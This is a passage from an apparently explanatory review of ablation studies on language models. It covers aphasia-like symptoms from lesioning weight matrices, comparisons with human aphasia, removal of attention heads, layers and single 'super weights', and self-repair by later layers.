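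Lesions to attention matrices produced symptoms about as often as lesions to feed-forward matrices (56.8% and 59.4% of responses). To test whether the mix of symptoms differed, Roll and colleagues calculated how often each of the 21 symptoms occurred after each lesion. Within each of 360 combinations of model, layer and severity, they subtracted the average attention frequencies from the average feed-forward frequencies, symptom by symptom. They then averaged each symptom's differences across the combinations. The square root of the sum of the 21 squared averages was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). At full ablation it was 8.05 (4.45 to 14.46).

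These distances show a consistent but small difference. Moving from one severity level to the next typically shifts a profile by 3.68 points, about as much as switching from attention to feed-forward lesions. Of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the split between feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The second-largest distance was close, at 3.27, and came from separating the query, key and value matrices from the rest. Given a single profile from a model it had not seen, a classifier identified whether the lesion was in attention or feed-forward with a balanced accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

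The evidence that feed-forward and attention lesions have different effects is stronger than the evidence for what the differences are. Unclear meaning was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. Of the eight largest differences, only these two remained clear after a correction for testing many symptoms. Roll and colleagues say that attention damage particularly impairs phonology and fluency, yet they class false starts as a fluency symptom. They also observe that query and key lesions resemble each other, as do value and output lesions, and relate this to the matrices' roles in the computation. At full severity, however, lesioning either matrix in a pair has the same effect, so some of the resemblance is guaranteed. The 8.05-point difference likewise compares removing the feed-forward block with an average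 of two attention lesions, one that flattens attention and one that removes its output.

### Whether feed-forward lesions are simply larger

A feed-forward matrix has many more weights than an attention matrix, so a lesion of the same severity deletes more of the model. In the first thirteen layers of Gemma, the gate matrices have 103.5 million weights and the key matrices 3.8 million. Roll and colleagues therefore compared lesioning each set of matrices with deleting the same number of weights at random. The location of the damage mattered more than the number of weights. Deleting the key matrices reduced the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, whereas random deletion left it at 27.3. Deleting the gate matrices reduced it to 1.0, whereas the matching random deletion raised it to 36.3.

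The symptom checklist did not show this contrast. In the same experiment, 80% of responses had at least one symptom after deletion of the key matrices, compared with 83% after random deletion. Targeted deletion of the gate matrices left only punctuation in the responses, which the checklist wasn't designed to describe. In that case, 90% of responses had a symptom, compared with 97% in the random control. A symptom count is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model is damaged, especially when the damage is severe.

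Roll and colleagues also paired each of 96 feed-forward lesions in Gemma and Llama with the attention lesion in the same layer whose effect on next-token probabilities was closest in size. The paired profiles differed by a median of 28.3 points. Pairing the lesions by their effect on the final residual stream gave the same median, and pairing by both measures gave 27.2. This is evidence against feed-forward lesions being only stronger versions of attention lesions. But each profile comes from a single lesion with 20 responses, so one response changes a symptom's rate by 5 points. Two attention lesions of matched strength would also differ, and without measuring that difference we can't tell how much of the 28 points comes from the type of block.

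### Depth, tuning and model size

The effect of a lesion depended strongly on its layer. Lesions in the last 30% of layers caused almost no symptoms. Semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning, peaked in the first half of the network, while missing function words and shortened sentences peaked in the very first layers. Phonological and fluency symptoms, such as near-miss words and restarts, peaked about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues find this order surprising because meaning is usually considered higher-level than word form. They speculate that early layers process meaning and syntax so that later layers can settle the details of the text.

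A simpler explanation for the early concentration of damage may be that an error in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, while an error near the end affects only a few. The late peak for phonological symptoms rests on few cases. A typical phonological symptom appeared in only 0.2% of lesioned outputs, but the depth map scales every symptom to the same range, so a rare symptom looks as prominent as a common one.

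Instruction-tuned models had an 81% lower symptom burden than their base versions, although the two versions' profiles had an average correlation of 0.86. The burden includes symptoms that would have appeared without a lesion. A base model hasn't learned to answer a question and stop, so it may repeat itself or wander off topic even when intact. The 81% difference therefore doesn't measure how much tuning protects a model from damage.

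Masking weights in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms in Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters. When Roll and colleagues masked several layers at once, the difference between gate and key matrices reappeared. Repetition loops occurred in 41% of responses with a quarter of the gate weights masked, compared with 2% with a quarter of the key weights masked. In the three-billion-parameter version, masking 75% of the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy on a small grammar test by 52.5 percentage points, while masking the key or up matrix left it near the baseline. The gate and up matrices are the same size, and masking either one completely would have the same effect, so the result fits the idea that shrinking the gate's input is especially harmful. However, the tests on larger models were small and used a different model family from the main study.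 They show that single-layer results from a small model need not hold in a larger one, but not how the threshold changes with size.

### One mask, one decoding method, one scorer

Roll and colleagues drew only one mask for each partial lesion. At severity 0.75, the standard deviation in the worked example is 1.7 times the mean, so two draws can produce quite different networks. To test the effect of redrawing at this severity, they measured features such as length and repetition in 1,600 Gemma responses, without a scorer. Replacing a lesion of the key matrix with a feed-forward lesion moved these features by 2.51 units on average, but redrawing the mask on the same matrix moved them by 2.42. In 480 responses that a second language model scored for symptoms, the corresponding distances were 17.3 and 13.5 points.

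A single partial lesion is therefore weak evidence about a matrix, because another random mask on the same matrix might have changed the result almost as much as lesioning a different matrix. The average over 360 combinations is more reliable, since the effects of individual masks tend to cancel. The comparison at full ablation avoids the problem. The depth map is more sensitive to the choice of mask, because it combines lesions at severities of 0.75 and 1 and divides them among layers.

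Greedy decoding also distorts the results. Once a model has repeated a phrase, the repetition can make that phrase the most probable continuation again, and greedy decoding always chooses the most probable continuation, so the loop continues. Roll and colleagues therefore reran some lesions with random sampling and a penalty for repeated words. In one such setting, the gate lesions' repetition loops disappeared, but gate and up profiles still resembled their greedy versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.67 (identical profiles would give 1). For key lesions the similarity was 0.07. Across 25 combinations of randomness and penalty, off-topic answers were more common after gate lesions than after key lesions in 24, and equally common in the other. Feed-forward lesions evidently have effects that persist when the decoding method changes, but the greedy profile of a key lesion reflects the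 decoding method at least as much as the lesion.

The automatic scoring is more doubtful. A second scorer, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of judgements, but most symptoms are rare, so two scorers can agree often by marking them absent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.455. On a balanced sample, the two scorers found similar differences between key and feed-forward lesions, 9.9 points for Gemma 4 and 9.2 for Gemini. However, they disagreed about which symptoms made up the difference, and the cosine between the directions of their differences was −0.38. With a third scorer, from the Qwen family, kappa fell to 0.026, which is practically chance.

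Ten simple text measurements that need no scorer, including the variety of words and the share of text copied from the prompt, also separated attention lesions from feed-forward lesions. But when Roll and colleagues statistically removed the influence of length, word variety and repetition from the symptom rates, the profile distance fell from 3.73 to 2.10 points, and repetition loops went from more common after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions to less common. They treat symptom names as descriptions under one fixed scoring method and put more weight on the whole profile.

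### Comparison with people who have aphasia

Roll and colleagues used the same battery to compare the models with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. The texts included 1,000 from each of five aphasia groups and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Human speakers and lesioned models shared symptoms, but at very different rates. Gemini marked unclear meaning in 45.2% of human texts and 14.4% of model outputs, and difficulty finding words in 22.2% of human texts and 0.3% of model outputs. Repetition loops occurred in 10.9% of human texts and 43.4% of model outputs.

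A comparison of only the longer narratives also includes intact models. The figures are the average percentage of texts showing a symptom in each category. The "other" category covers repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers.

| Source of the texts | Semantic | Syntactic | Fluency | Phonological | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with aphasia or controls | 18.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
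| Lesioned models | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 33.4 |
| Intact models | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 |

The last two rows are almost the same, so most of the symptoms in lesioned models' narratives were present before the lesion, presumably because the base models loop under greedy decoding. This doesn't explain the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions, because both start from the same intact model, but it does weaken the comparison with humans. Some of the gap between models and humans comes from a difference in the amount of damage. The average for lesioned models includes mild lesions and late-layer lesions that have almost no effect, whereas five-sixths of the full human sample came from people with a diagnosed impairment.

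Other evidence for a gap depends less directly on average rates. In a sample labelled by speech-language pathologists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human texts, but only three did in model outputs. A rule for recognising classical aphasia syndromes matched 50 of 306 human texts and none of 255 model outputs. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and don't follow from disrupted language processing in general.

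Several studies report closer matches. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, disabled parts of a Chinese model that can describe images. They compared its descriptions of a standard clinical picture with those of 51 patients. Disabling one layer or one attention head made the output most similar to that of patients with Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. The differences were small. A word-overlap score averaged 0.09 for Wernicke's, 0.08 for global aphasia (severe impairment of all language) and 0.06 for Broca's, in which speech is effortful and grammatically reduced.

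Wang and Li then fine-tuned the model on healthy speakers' descriptions to find the most influential 1% of weights in each of its 224 weight matrices. Disrupting these weights in sixteen matrices produced output like Broca's aphasia, while five matrices were enough for Wernicke's and three for global aphasia. From this they infer that Broca's aphasia is the hardest to reproduce. The longer preprint on these simulations, *Emergent modularity in large language models*, also classes conduction aphasia as easy to reproduce and anomic aphasia, a difficulty in finding words, as hard. The match with global aphasia illustrates a weakness of similarity scores, because output with little meaning can resemble severe aphasia whatever the cause. In this case the lesioned model printed strings of random symbols, which Wang and Li attribute to damage to its encoding of Chinese characters.

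In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports that lesions to chosen experts replicate the profiles of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added two controls, an ordinary model of the same family and random lesions of the same size. They fine-tuned copies of each model on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's, and ranked experts, or groups of neurons in the ordinary model, by how much they contributed to this fine-tuning. In the original models, they then overwrote up to 2% of the top-ranked parts with random weights. They tested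 the lesioned models on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test with a maximum score of 100.

Lesions to the selected parts lowered the score more than random lesions did, which is good evidence that the ranking found parts important for language. In the mixture-of-experts model, lesions to parts selected for Wernicke's aphasia caused a faster decline than lesions to those selected for Broca's, while in the ordinary model the two curves converged. These results are weaker evidence for distinct syndromes, because the score is a sum over fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming, and two different impairments can give the same total. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the clinical cutoff of 93.8, so even slight damage would count as aphasia. The classifier that separated Broca-like from Wernicke-like text was applied to the fine-tuned copies,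 not the lesioned models. The evidence that the lesioned models failed in different ways is a handful of answers to "How are you today?", such as a bare "Yes" after the Broca lesion.

The strongest reported match with patients' behaviour comes from picture naming. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) disrupted one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by multiplying weights by random factors. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of the layer affected, with 50 random draws for each. For 79.5% of 278 patients, they found a setting that reproduced how often the patient gave each of seven kinds of response. The model too rarely produced words that merely sound like the target, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". This search shows that a damaged model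 can reproduce most patients' patterns, but it doesn't show that damage normally produces them.

A follow-up by much of the same group, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), avoids fitting a setting to each patient. It tested whether the same pictures caused the same errors in the model and in 88 patients. Because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, the researchers predicted agreement for errors of meaning but not for sound-alike words or for invented words unrelated to the target. The correlations were close to zero for the two categories where they expected no agreement and 0.32 to 0.50 for the other six. This supports the prediction, although they had made no firm prediction for two of those six, failures to respond and invented words that resemble the target.

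These findings are largely compatible with those of Roll and colleagues, because a study that selects lesions, or searches for the best one, tests whether some damage can produce a human-like pattern, while a study that masks every matrix in turn tests what damage usually produces. Roll and colleagues also found some matches when they searched for the best ones, but only one remained significant after correction across the whole table. This was between the profile for key lesions and that of people with anomic aphasia, which had a cosine similarity of 0.81. The key-lesion profile also had a similarity of 0.70 with that of people without aphasia, so the match is hardly specific to a disorder.

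Roll and colleagues also tested whether a lesion makes the model assign higher probability to aphasic speech. Intact Gemma gave lower probability to responses from people with aphasia than to those from people without it. Deleting a gate matrix raised the probability of both, and the gap between the groups stayed about the same. Neither this lesion nor the key-matrix lesion they tried brought the model's predictions closer to aphasic speech in particular.

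### Replacing weights by their mean

Masking a matrix, like other ablations, can put the network in an unfamiliar state. Roll and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work by Peter Hase and colleagues on explanations that delete parts of an input. To reduce this concern, they repeated some lesions in Gemma, setting the masked weights to the mean of the weights instead of zero. These lesions covered the key, gate, up and down matrices in four layers, at severities of 0.75 and 1.

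The weights in these matrices average close to zero. When Roll and colleagues replaced weights with the mean of the whole matrix, the replacement values had a norm (the square root of the summed squares) only 0.2% as large as that of the originals. The effect on next-token probabilities differed from that of zeroing by a median of about 2%, and the contrast between key and feed-forward lesions pointed in a similar direction to the contrast under zeroing, with a cosine of 0.81. Using the mean of each row or column gave larger replacement values, though still under 5% of the originals, and the contrast agreed less well with the one under zeroing, with cosines of 0.38 and 0.40.

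This control can rule out a narrow objection, that the results depend on the weights being exactly zero. It can't rule out that they depend on unfamiliar states, because a matrix of near-zero weights produces nearly the same unfamiliar state as a matrix of zeros. The word "mean" is misleading here if it suggests the mean ablation of the previous section, which preserves the constant part of a component's output. Here, the average is over weights. If every weight in a matrix is the same number *c*, each entry of the output becomes

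$$\sum_i c\,x_i = c\sum_i x_i$$

so all entries are equal, a pattern that a trained matrix would hardly ever produce. Roll and colleagues' appendix draws the appropriately narrow conclusion that zero isn't uniquely responsible for the size of the disturbance. Their discussion of limitations goes further and presents the control as mitigating the concern about unfamiliar states. The control also used only next-token probabilities and simple text features, so it doesn't establish that the symptoms would be the same.

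A more informative control, at least for full ablations, would replace the matrix's output with its average over real prompts. If the symptoms persisted, losing that average could not be their main cause. For partial masks, a researcher could compare the resulting activations directly with natural ones. Roll and colleagues measured how far lesions push the residual stream from its intact value. Feed-forward lesions pushed it about twice as far as key lesions in Gemma and ten times as far in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their matched pairs equalise the size of this change at the last layer, but two lesions that move the stream equally far may still differ in whether ordinary text could produce the resulting state.

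## Removing attention heads, layers and single weights

The size of an ablation is a poor guide to the damage it does. This is true of whole heads and layers as well as the weight matrices that Roll and colleagues lesioned. In some models, removing one particular weight does more damage than removing thousands of others.

### Attention heads

Two 2019 studies of translation models made head removal a common experiment. In these models, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in an English–French model and measured the change in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed, and in four of those cases the score improved. In most layers, keeping only the best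 head was enough. The clearest exception was the last layer of the attention connecting the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the model's score of 36 by more than 13 points.

Heads that a model can spare one at a time aren't all dispensable together. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact model, and estimated the head's importance from the sensitivity of the loss to that variable:

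$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps texts on which the head helps from cancelling out those on which it hurts. They then removed heads in order of increasing importance, 10% at a time. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the text classifier BERT, before performance fell noticeably. Removing more made it drop sharply. Kadem and Zheng point out that heads can compensate for one another, so a head's importance depends on which others remain.

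Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. They attached a learned gate to each head, penalised open gates and continued training the encoder while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could adapt, unlike those in Michel and colleagues' experiment. Voita and colleagues' result therefore shows how many heads a model needs if it can relearn the task, while Michel and colleagues' shows how many a trained model depends on without further training. Voita and colleagues also found that heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were removed last. With 17 heads left, at least one head still performed each role they had identified.

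In decoder-only models, which include most current language models, a few heads can be critical. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions, then zeroed about ten of the heads that had become active during this training. Scores on every benchmark fell sharply, often to nearly zero. Other heads can be removed with little effect. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed near its baseline after the removal of heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, while removing other heads had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The heads that attend to the marker are concentrated in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this attention pattern was a less reliable sign that a head was dispensable.

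### How a network can skip a layer

To explain why a model can often do without a layer, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write the final stream of a model with *L* layers as

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f\big(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where *x*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the input to layer ℓ, θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the layer's weights and *f* is what the layer adds. If the terms were numerous and independent, losing one would hardly matter. But each layer's input contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Deleting layer ℓ removes its term from the sum and also gives layer ℓ + 1 the input *x*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> instead of *x*<sup>(ℓ+1)</sup>. The two inputs differ by exactly what the deleted layer would have added, so a small addition should be safe to remove. Gromov and colleagues also predicted that deep layers would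 be safer to remove than shallow ones, because fewer later layers receive the altered stream.

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes deleting the layers of a transformer one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Image-recognition networks with residual connections had shown the same pattern in 2016.

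In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original models' accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, since all later layers were trained on a residual stream that it had already processed.

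Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on these results and other measurements. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next layers build up features of the text, layers past the midpoint turn those features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen the prediction. The deletion results support the first and last stages better than the middle two. Deleting a middle layer does little damage on either side of the proposed boundary between the second and third stages, so the evidence for that boundary comes mainly from other measurements, such as predictions read directly from the residual stream after each layer. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

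### Choosing layers to remove

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+1)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\, \lVert x^{(\ell+1)}\rVert}\right]$$

A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores close to zero, and Men and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring layers first. The table gives benchmark scores before and after they removed about a quarter of each model's parameters without retraining. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which guessing would score 25. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in XSum it writes a summary.

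| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The models kept 85–92% of their performance on average across 13 benchmarks, but both smaller models lost the ability to summarise. The damage also depended on which part of a layer was removed. Removing the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's feed-forward block raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention raised it to 7.65.

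Gromov and colleagues removed a contiguous block of layers, choosing the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, and then briefly retrained the model. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was 45–55% of layers for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. Loss on ordinary text rose steadily, with no jump at the threshold.

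Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of a layer's importance. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.995, so the layer's Block Influence is only 0.005, but a later layer that uses only the second entry depends entirely on that addition. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has that score, yet removing that layer reduces accuracy from perfect to zero.

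In real models, a layer's score only partly predicts how removing the layer affects accuracy. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo, for example, has a low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset.

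Hinostroza and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy drops when each layer is removed, remove the least important one, and measure again. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed, the average score fell from 70.0 to 67.5, compared with 59.5 when layers were chosen by cosine similarity. The method took 4.6 hours on average instead of nine minutes, and it chose layers separately for each benchmark using that benchmark's training data. The result shows that some subset of layers is enough for a given task, but the intact model may still use the others. When one set of layers had to serve every task, the advantage depended heavily on the data used to choose them. After brief retraining, removing even a random quarter of the layers caused a similar loss of accuracy.

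Block Influence remains a useful approximation that takes little compute. In a test in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), it ranked layers for removal better than the paper's own measure, which describes how the whole model uses its depth. The case for removing deep layers is weaker. In two models trained for *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), one with the usual normalisation before each block and one with a variant of normalisation after it, removing a deeper layer did more damage, except that this pattern began only after the first layer. Gromov and colleagues' argument from the number of later layers can't be the whole explanation, since it predicts the opposite.

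### Tasks with several steps or long answers

Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined as soon as they removed any layers, whereas its MMLU scores stayed flat at first. They suggested that deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B with their own ranking of which layers to remove, and accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. The early decline on HellaSwag was therefore partly a result of removing the wrong layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell little after they removed two layers, but it held up less well than HellaSwag accuracy when they removed more.

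Later studies find more damage when the model has to write out its answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Summarisation stayed largely stable, but removing certain layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming, and the critical layers differed between models. The summarisation result is compatible with the collapse on XSum in the table, where the smaller models had lost about a quarter of their parameters. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), removing one or two layers can severely reduce what a model gains from writing a longer chain of reasoning or from making more attempts. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) describes reasoning models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit when a dynamic layer-skipping method removed 20% of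 their depth.

One possible reason is that errors accumulate. If damage caused an irrecoverable error at 1% of tokens, a one-token answer would be free of such errors 99% of the time, and a 300-token solution only 5% of the time. Gromov and colleagues found evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because MMLU accuracy kept its flat region when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. But the intact model scored about 43% this way and about 69% when it answered directly, so its written reasoning may not have contributed much to the answers.

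Even for short answers, the measured effect of pruning depends on the question format. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) follows questions that a model could answer both freely and by multiple choice before pruning. After pruning, the model often still picked the right option but no longer produced the answer without being shown the options. To pick an option, a model only has to score the right answer above a few alternatives, whereas in free generation the right token has to score above every other token in the vocabulary. Multiple-choice scores can therefore stay high after an ablation that has already damaged the model's text generation.

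### A random control of equal size

If removing six layers of one type ruins a model, removing any six layers might have done the same. To test this, researchers use a matched random control: they remove the same number of components at random, and repeat this with several draws. The results are evidence about the type of component only if the damage from the targeted removal differs from the damage from the random ones.

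Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, applied this control to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with 24 layers. Six layers use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, which takes less computation and carries forward a running summary of the text. The researchers skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward blocks, and measured perplexity, which is 7.6 in the intact model.

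| Layers removed | Targeted perplexity | Average perplexity over five random draws |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 ordinary attention layers | 625 | 41,154 |

Benchmark accuracy averaged about 0.2 after removing either the six attention layers or six random layers, which left almost no room for a difference between them. Perplexity suggests that the attention layers are much easier to spare, but this conclusion depends on one of the five random draws. That draw included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Without it, random removal was less harmful than removing the attention layers. The first layer uses linear attention, so the targeted removal could never include it, whereas a random draw includes it a quarter of the time. A control that matched the depth of the removed layers as well as their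 number would avoid this problem.

In the second hybrid, Falcon-H1-0.5B, the effect of removing a component depended strongly on its depth. Each of the model's 36 blocks contains an attention path and a state-space path, another mechanism that summarises earlier text. Removing the state-space path from the first twelve blocks reduced MMLU accuracy from 0.57 to 0.26, while removing it from the last twelve reduced accuracy only to 0.54. Removal from the last twelve still lowered the GSM8K score from 0.40 to 0.16, although the researchers tested only 50 problems.

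Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pure transformer with 24 layers, and divided each model's perplexity by its own baseline. Removing six layers raised perplexity about 640,850-fold in the transformer and 5,398-fold in the hybrid, a ratio of 119. The ratio was 20 when they removed 18 layers. They suggest that the hybrid's remaining type of layer may partly compensate for the missing type.

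The comparison gives little support to that explanation. The two models differ in size and generation as well as in architecture, and one model of each kind is too few to tell which difference matters. The hybrid's six-layer average depends on the single draw that included its first layer, so the ratio of 119 could change greatly with another set of draws. Perplexity also exaggerates differences between badly damaged models. A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand here, but the hybrid exceeded a million with 18 layers removed, which is worse than uniform guessing. In cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, the six-layer averages correspond to rises of about 13.4 for the transformer and 8.6 for the hybrid, both large enough to ruin a model.

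### Single weights and very large activations

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues showed that zeroing one weight can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other large weights did far less damage. The critical weight is in the down matrix of an early feed-forward block, where it multiplies a large neuron value and adds the product to one entry of the residual stream.

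The result is a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a handful of values that can be 100,000 times larger than others. They typically occur at the first token and at a few other tokens, such as an early full stop. Later layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the value persists through most of the network.

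Normalisation turns this value into a nearly constant signal. Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. RMSNorm divides by about 15.7, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.06. Later attention heads receive almost the same vector at that position whatever the token was, so they compute almost the same key and value. A head with nothing useful to contribute can therefore attend to this position and add little more than a constant to the stream. This would explain the finding in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that many heads focused on the first token were dispensable.

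Without the critical weight, the large activation collapses and the first token loses its special key. Heads that would have attended to that token presumably spread their attention over other tokens and add unwanted information to the residual stream. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the damaged model gave more probability to common function words such as "the". Restoring the large activation recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways.

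When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, the model's performance collapsed, but setting them to their average over many texts left it essentially unchanged. These values must be large for the model to work, yet they carry almost no information about the particular text. The collapse is an extreme example of how zeroing can remove a useful constant that mean ablation preserves.

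Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, define outlier dimensions as entries of the last layer's output that are extreme on at least half of all inputs, not just at special tokens. Pythia 12B has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Zeroing them reduced its next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random entries never changed accuracy by more than 0.1% in any of the eight models tested. The comparison is clear because the random draws hardly differed from one another.

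The outlier dimensions affect the output directly, through unembedding weights that tend to favour frequent tokens. The other dimensions outweigh them when the context favours a rarer word. With the outlier dimensions zeroed, Pythia predicted 11,116 distinct tokens across the test texts instead of 7,504. With everything else zeroed, it predicted only 195, mostly words like "the" and "a", and was still right 4.7% of the time. Extremely large activations don't always have this role. OPT 13B's four outlier dimensions are even more extreme relative to its other activations, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Their contributions to the logits of the words they might be expected to favour cancel almost exactly.

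## How later layers compensate for an ablation

To measure how far later parts of a network compensate for an ablated head, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit directly. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the result is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this case downstream breakage, because later components work worse without the head's output.

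### From one task to general text

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first example in 2022, in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads, called backup name movers, copied the name instead. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

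In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer once an earlier one was ablated. Several feed-forward layers that had lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations of middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance.

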